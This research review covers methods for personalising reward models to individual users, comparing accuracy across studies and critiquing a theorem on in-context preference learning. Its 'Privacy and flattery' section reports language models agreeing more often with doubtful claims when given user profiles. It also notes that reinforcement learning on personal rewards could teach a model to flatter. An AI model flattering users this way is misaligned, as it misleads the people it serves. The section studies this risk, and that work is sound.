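An ordinary classifier scored 62.6% without any choices from the new person. The average ranking would therefore have served someone who had made only five choices better than their own weights. Accuracy improved as the number of training raters rose from 20 to 100. As people's tastes became more diverse, the classifier got worse, while a reward-feature model with at least 32 features lost almost no accuracy.

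The researchers also took the ordinary classifier, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer to each new person's ten choices. This scored 62.9%, hardly better than before. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters do not capture how people differ, which is the same limit shown in the worked example. But the refitted layer had 1,024 weights per person instead of 32, so ten choices may have been too few to fit them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given ten choices in the prompt with no fitting, did about as well as guessing.

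Simulated people like these suit the model unusually well because their preferences are weighted sums and they never contradict themselves. A harder test used public reward models in place of simulated people, holding one out each time as the new person. With 50 choices, the reward-feature model matched or beat the ordinary classifier in most cases.

### Experiments with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the person's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer tailored to those weights. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is direct evidence that a few choices can improve answers for real users, although the features came from simulated preferences.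 Some of the gain may not come from personalisation, because the volunteers never compared their tailored answers with answers tailored to someone else.

Fifteen choices are a lot to ask of a new user, so it matters which pairs the user sees. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair whose prediction varies most across the weights that are still plausible. In their simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

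Tests on existing human data have given conflicting results. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, using about four examples from each new user, and on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, using 50 examples from each. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) later repeated both tests in *One Adapts to Any* while developing a rival method. The table shows accuracy for new users.

| Model | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | Reddit, Bose and colleagues | Reddit, Cai and colleagues |
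|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.0 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
| Cai and colleagues' method | – | 64.9 | – | 69.0 |

It is unclear why LoRe's 10-point lead on PRISM became a 1-point deficit. Cai and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak result for LoRe, but a third group, whose model appears below, also found that three earlier personalised models did worse than an ordinary classifier on PRISM. The lower figures therefore seem more likely to be right. With only about four examples per person, personal weights have little or no advantage over a single shared ranking.

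Cai and colleagues' remedy is to learn good starting weights, $w_0$. A new person's weights then come from one or a few small steps away from them:

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_u(w_0)$$

where $L_u$ is the loss on that person's choices and $\alpha$ is the step size. During training, the model takes such a step for each rater using a tenth of the rater's data, then adjusts $w_0$ and the features to improve its predictions on the rest. A newcomer who has made no choices gets the ranking for $w_0$, whereas the penalty in the worked example would leave them at 50% on everything. Without this training, accuracy for new users on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%.

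An average can hide people the model serves badly. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM's new users, Cai and colleagues' method was right only 37.9% of the time. That figure may partly reflect chance, because people with few test pairs can land in the worst tenth by bad luck. If each person had ten test pairs and the method's true accuracy were 65% for everyone, the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

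These methods need each user's recorded preferences between answers, which many datasets lack. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could test them on only one of its three families of tasks, because the other two had a history for each user but no such preferences.

### A scoring scheme for each user

A language model already knows a good deal about what people tend to like, so it may need fewer choices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, use this knowledge in a generative reward model that writes a new scoring scheme for each user and prompt:

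1. The model reads three of the user's past choices and describes what this person probably wants from an answer to the current prompt.
2. It turns the description into weighted criteria, such as 30 points for helpfulness and 20 for accuracy, and scores the answers.
3. It repeats this $m$ times, because any single description may be wrong.
4. It finds the $n$ most similar users in the same cluster and scores the answers according to their preferences too.

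The final score adds two averages:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k^{\text{similar}}$$

Similar users' preferences can therefore override the user's own. If the user's own schemes give A an average of 6 and B an average of 7, but similar users' schemes give A an average of 8 and B an average of 5, A wins with a total of 14 to B's 12.

To train the model, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write example schemes, kept the good ones, and taught Llama models to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward schemes for ranking the user's chosen answer first and for covering preferences the user had stated but the model had not seen. A final stage focused on hard cases.

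The next table gives accuracy for 8-billion-parameter models on conversations selected for showing personal differences.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM, one scheme | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| 16 own schemes | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| 32 own schemes | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| 16 own schemes, 8 similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 16 own schemes, 16 similar users | 72.6 | 64.6 |
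| 8 similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

Adding eight similar users helped about as much as writing 16 more schemes for the user, but adding 16 instead of eight cancelled the gain. The formula gives similar users as a group half the weight, however many there are, so the gain probably disappeared because the extra eight were less similar.

P-GenRM also needs a minimum number of past choices from each person. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth did not improve it. With fewer than three choices, it did worse than the ordinary classifier, as the reward-feature model did with five choices.

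Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM separately on new users, with questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset it had not trained on. Each reward model saw three past interactions per user and scored answers from six language models. The researchers compared each reward model's ranking of the six with a reference ranking by three language-model judges using criteria specific to each user. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the six models being ranked. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, a very small lead over the 0.619 of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. With six items and no ties, the correlation can change only in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM was one step ahead in two categories and one step behind in the third. The test also ranks whole language models, so it provides little evidence about whether P-GenRM can predict what a particular new user would choose.

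### Privacy and flattery

The two approaches require different personal data. A reward-feature model requires a record of which choices came from the same rater, but not the rater's identity. Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer could train the features centrally and fit each person's weights locally, which takes much less computing power. The weights could still reveal personal information. If one feature tracked religious content, its weight would show how much a person likes such content. When P-GenRM borrows from similar users, it uses their past choices, so its operator has to keep those histories available. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models which combine personal information from several sources may bring up sensitive details where they are socially inappropriate. That warning concerns information in a model's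 context, which is much more detailed than fitted weights.

A model that learns what someone chooses may also learn to reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often people prefer the more agreeable of two answers. In Anthropic's early data, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. People's preference for agreement is therefore weak on average, and much of it is harmless because the user was right. But personal weights are meant to capture how someone differs from the average, so if a feature recorded agreement, someone who usually chose flattering answers would get a large weight on it.

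The closest evidence on personalisation comes from written profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models messages designed to get them to agree with a doubtful claim. Placing a description of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, but reports no increase from user context in GPT 5.1. Both studies tested models that write answers, so they show that personal information can encourage flattery, but not how much fitted weights would add.

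Barreto and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but suggest that the language model can act as a safeguard when the personal reward only picks among answers the model has already written, since accurate candidates would differ mainly in style. That protection would weaken if a developer used the reward for reinforcement learning, because the model could learn to write flattering answers that it would seldom have produced before. Barreto and colleagues also note that it should be easy to add hand-built features for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could give those features the same large weight for everyone, so that a person's choices would adjust only the other weights.

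## Inferring a preference from examples in the prompt

Reward-feature models run a small fitting procedure for each new person. A reward model could skip this step by inferring the person's preference from some of their past choices, included in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. Language models learn many tasks this way, which researchers call in-context learning. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei examine whether it works for preferences. They conclude that choices alone are not enough and that the model also needs to know how long each choice took, but their proof supports a much narrower conclusion.

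### A small model that reads choices

Sun, Xu and Wei assume that each person has a list of weights $\theta$ on features the model has already learned. For each pair of answers, let $\Delta$ be the second answer's features minus the first's, and let $z$ be $+1$ if the person chooses the second answer and $-1$ if not. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the person chooses the second answer with probability $\sigma(\langle\Delta,\theta\rangle)$.

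The model they analyse has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. Given $N$ example choices and a new pair, it predicts that the second answer will win with probability

$$\sigma\big(\hat\mu^{\top} U \Delta_{\text{new}}\big), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\Delta_l$$

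Each $z_l\Delta_l$ is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, so $\hat\mu$ is the average of these differences. Training on data from many people sets the matrix $U$, which then stays fixed. The model therefore estimates each person's weights by applying the same linear transformation to that person's average difference.

With unlimited examples, the average settles at

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh\big(\tfrac12\langle\Delta,\theta\rangle\big)\,\Delta\big]$$

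where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at $-1$ and $1$.

### What the theorem proves

To predict everyone correctly, $U$ would have to turn $\mu(\theta)$ back into $\theta$ for every person. But $\mu(\theta)$ is a nonlinear function of $\theta$, which a linear transformation like $U$ generally can't invert. According to the paper's Theorem 2, for some populations the predicted probabilities stay wrong for some people even with unlimited examples and perfect training.

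The proof uses one feature, which always differs by $+1$ or $-1$ between the answers, so $\mu(\theta) = \tanh(\theta/2)$. The right value of $U$ is then about 2.2 for someone with a weight of 1 and 6.0 for someone with a weight of 6, and training has to compromise. In the proof's population, people's chances of choosing the answer with more of the feature range evenly from 0 to 100%. The best compromise works out at about 2.6, which gives these predictions:

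| Person's weight | True chance of choosing the answer with more of the feature | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 93% |

The model never predicts more than about 93%, however many examples it is given. But it always ranks the right answer higher, so this doesn't lower its pairwise accuracy.

With more features, the same model can also get rankings wrong. Suppose the answers in each example differ by $+1$ or $-1$ in both brevity and detail, with all combinations equally common, and a person has weights of 4 for brevity and 2 for detail. The chosen answer minus the rejected one then averages about 0.88 for brevity and 0.12 for detail. If $U$ multiplies both averages by the same number, the model gives brevity 7.5 times the weight of detail, while the person gives it only twice the weight. If a new answer scores 1 point lower on brevity and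 3 points higher on detail than its rival, the person would choose it 88% of the time, but the model scores the rival higher.

### Binary choices still determine the weights

Sun, Xu and Wei conclude more broadly from the theorem that adapting to new people from binary choices is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". They argue that a choice records which answer someone preferred but not by how much, so people with different weights may be indistinguishable.

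The person in the last example is easy to identify from many choices, though, because the frequency of each choice shows how strong their preferences are, which no single choice can show. When one answer is both shorter and more detailed, they choose it 99.75% of the time, which means a lead of 6 on the Bradley-Terry scale. When they have to give up detail for brevity, they choose the shorter answer 88% of the time, a lead of 2. Their two weights must therefore add up to 6 and differ by 2, which gives 4 for brevity and 2 for detail.

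The same holds in general. The average $\mu(\theta)$ is the gradient of

$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[2\log\cosh\big(\tfrac12\langle\Delta,\theta\rangle\big)\big]$$

and the curvature of $G$ in any direction $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sech}^2\big(\tfrac12\langle\Delta,\theta\rangle\big)\,\langle\Delta,v\rangle^2\big]$$

This is positive in every direction if the features have full rank, meaning that the pairs differ in every direction. The paper already assumes this condition for its first theorem. Under it, $G$ is strictly convex, so its gradient is never the same at two different points. Two people with different weights therefore always have different averages.

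Ordinary logistic regression finds the right weights. If the person's true weights are $\theta^*$, its average loss with unlimited choices is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac12 G(\theta) - \tfrac12\langle\mu(\theta^*),\theta\rangle$$

The minimum is where $\mu(\theta) = \mu(\theta^*)$, which holds only at $\theta = \theta^*$. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) likewise gives a formula in which the estimate from choices alone converges to the true weights.

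Theorem 2 is therefore a limit on the linear decoder, not on binary data or on transformers in general (the type of neural network behind most language models). *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximately perform logistic regression on examples in their prompt, with near-optimal error under standard assumptions. The proof does not establish whether a language model learns to do this from ordinary training.

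### What response times add

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Sun, Xu and Wei describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily towards one answer until it reaches a boundary and the person chooses. The stronger the preference, the faster the drift. If $t$ is the decision time, then

$$\langle\Delta,\theta\rangle = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid \Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[t \mid \Delta]}$$

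For a lead of 2, the average of $z$ is 0.762 and the average time is 0.190 in the model's units. Half their ratio is 2, which is the lead. Decision times are most useful when a preference is strong. Raising the lead from 6 to 8 hardly changes the choices (99.75% against 99.97%) but shortens the average decision by a quarter.

The researchers replace $z$ in the model's average with $z/t$. The average then becomes a linear function of the weights, so one matrix $U$ can decode it for everyone. They prove that the prediction error for any new type of person shrinks towards zero as three numbers grow: the examples per prompt in training, the examples from the new type, and $K$, the number of people with identical weights who judge each pair. For each pair, the model divides the average choice of these $K$ people by their average time.

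But if many identical people judged each pair, nobody would need to time them, because the share who chose an answer would be enough to calculate its lead. If 88% chose it, its lead would be $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. When a single user judges each pair once, $K = 1$, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the error will vanish, however many examples the user provides.

A better reason to use response times is that they can reduce the number of choices needed. Sawarni and colleagues show that the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the weights when only choices are used, but much more slowly with response times. Large weights make choices nearly certain, so each choice provides little information. In the one-feature example, estimating a weight of 6 as precisely as a weight of 1 would take about 80 times as many choices.

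### Results on simulated and real choices

In the first experiment, simulated people's choices and response times followed the drift-diffusion model. The people in the training population had weights from two clusters, and the new people had weights from a third. Sun, Xu and Wei tested the linear model and GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

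| Model | Information in the examples | People like those in training | New kind of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Choices | 93.6 | 78.3 |
| | Choices and times | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-2 | Choices | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| | Choices and times | 90.5 | 87.5 |

Adding response times helped a lot with new people and hurt slightly with familiar ones. The researchers take the drop for new people as confirmation of their theory. But Theorem 2 also applies to people within the training population, so it doesn't explain why the models did so well on them. More likely, the models learned what the two clusters had in common and relied on it for the third. GPT-2 isn't limited to a linear decoder, yet it had the larger drop. Training on more varied people might have helped as much as adding response times.

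The second experiment used real food choices by 42 people. Each option was a pair of foods, and the person would receive one of the two at random. The researchers treated a few participants as a new type and trained GPT-2 on the rest.

| Information in the examples | People tested | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Like those in training | 60.6 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
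| | New type | 58.1 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
| Choices and times | Like those in training | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| | New type | 60.5 | 66.7 | 70.5 |

For the new type, the benefit of response times grew from 2.4 points with four examples to 7.4 with 16, which is evidence that response times can carry useful information. But the participants had already rated every food, and the model's features came from those ratings, so the model had information about each person's tastes in food before it was given any choices. A reward model for chatbot answers would have no such ratings. Neither experiment included logistic regression on the same choices, which would have shown how much could be inferred from the choices alone.

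### Timing people who read long answers

A labelling website can easily record response times, but someone comparing two chatbot answers spends much of that time reading. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), an earlier method built on the same psychological model, splits response time into decision time and non-decision time, which includes taking in the options. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. Their own experiments used simulated response times, even when the images were real.

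Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested response times as a signal of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. Their method uses only the order of the times, ranking comparisons within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. It trains the reward model to score the chosen answer further above the rejected one when the choice was faster.

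Even with these precautions, response times were not a useful signal. The annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and justify their choice, which may have obscured the time they took to decide. Using their ratings of strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, while using agreement between the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. A developer can use agreement when several people label each pair, but a single user can't supply it. The 28 volunteers in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues got better answers after 15 choices each, without any timing.

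### Full-size language models given past choices

The linear model and GPT-2 do not show what a modern language model can learn from a user's choices. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested Llama judges on users of Chatbot Arena and participants in PRISM, selecting conversations where tastes were likely to differ. For each user, they tried different sets of past choices as examples and kept the set that helped the judge best predict some of the user's other choices. The table compares these judges with unpersonalised classifiers of the same size, trained on thousands of comparisons from the same two sources, possibly including some of the test users' own past choices.

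| Dataset | Parameters (billions) | Judge, no examples | Judge, with examples | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 69.0 |
| | 8 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 68.3 |
| | 70 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 71.5 |
| PRISM | 3 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 61.7 |
| | 8 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 64.3 |
| | 70 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 63.5 |

Only the largest judge gained much from the examples, and it still did worse than a classifier that scored answers the same way for every user. Knowing what people on a website generally prefer helped more than seeing a few of one person's choices. Zhang and colleagues found similar gains, between 1.6 and 4.2 points, when they put users' raw histories in the prompt for judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

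With the full SynthesizeMe method, which also writes a description of the user, the 70-billion-parameter judge gained about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena for each additional example of the user's choices, from 2 to 15. Some of this gain may come from differences in the users tested, because only those with at least 15 recorded choices could be tested with 15, and heavy users may be easier to predict.

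In *FaST* (2025), by contrast, judges that saw all of a user's training choices in the prompt did little better than guessing, even when they first wrote a description of the user. A model that instead fitted one weight per feature did well, and on one dataset it kept its accuracy with as few as 16 examples. The choices must therefore have contained information that the prompted judges failed to extract.

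### Reading the answers but not the labels

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models use such examples. They trained small models (0.5 and 1 billion parameters) to score answers after reading a user's past choices. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, so that the prompt described someone with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the models' initially correct predictions stayed the same.

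The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, including them raised the smaller model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on test data was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models picked up other clues, such as which questions a user had asked before, instead of learning which answers the user liked. Larger models may do better, since they gained more from examples in the SynthesizeMe study, but nobody in these studies ran the label-swapping test on them.

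Their remedy is to write each choice into a small part of the model's weights, with a separate temporary copy for each user. If $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, each example changes these weights $W$ by

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a direction that training has linked to higher rewards. A new answer then scores higher if it resembles the answers this user chose more than those they rejected. The update takes a single pass through the model, so it is much faster than ordinary fine-tuning.

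The next table gives the smaller model's accuracy on three datasets of simulated users. The fitted weights use the method by Cai and colleagues.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Fitted personal weights | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Temporary weights | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Swapping the labels now changed 78% of the correct predictions. The update sums the differences between chosen and rejected answers, which is nearly the same summary that Sun, Xu and Wei analysed, and it uses no response times. The update's success doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because a model can rank answers well while getting the probabilities wrong, and this model also learns features that suit the update. But it shows that binary choices can support much better adaptation than the prompted models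 achieved.

Real users would be harder to predict, because they don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If the two sessions were independent and tastes had not changed, even a model that knew exactly how likely each person was to choose each answer would be right at most 80% of the time. It would reach 80% only if every choice was equally uncertain. If 64% of the pairs were toss-ups and people were entirely consistent on the rest, it would be right 68% of the time. The sample is small, and close calls may be more common in that study than elsewhere. Still, a judge that scores 62% after seeing a few past choices may be closer to the best possible score than it looks.
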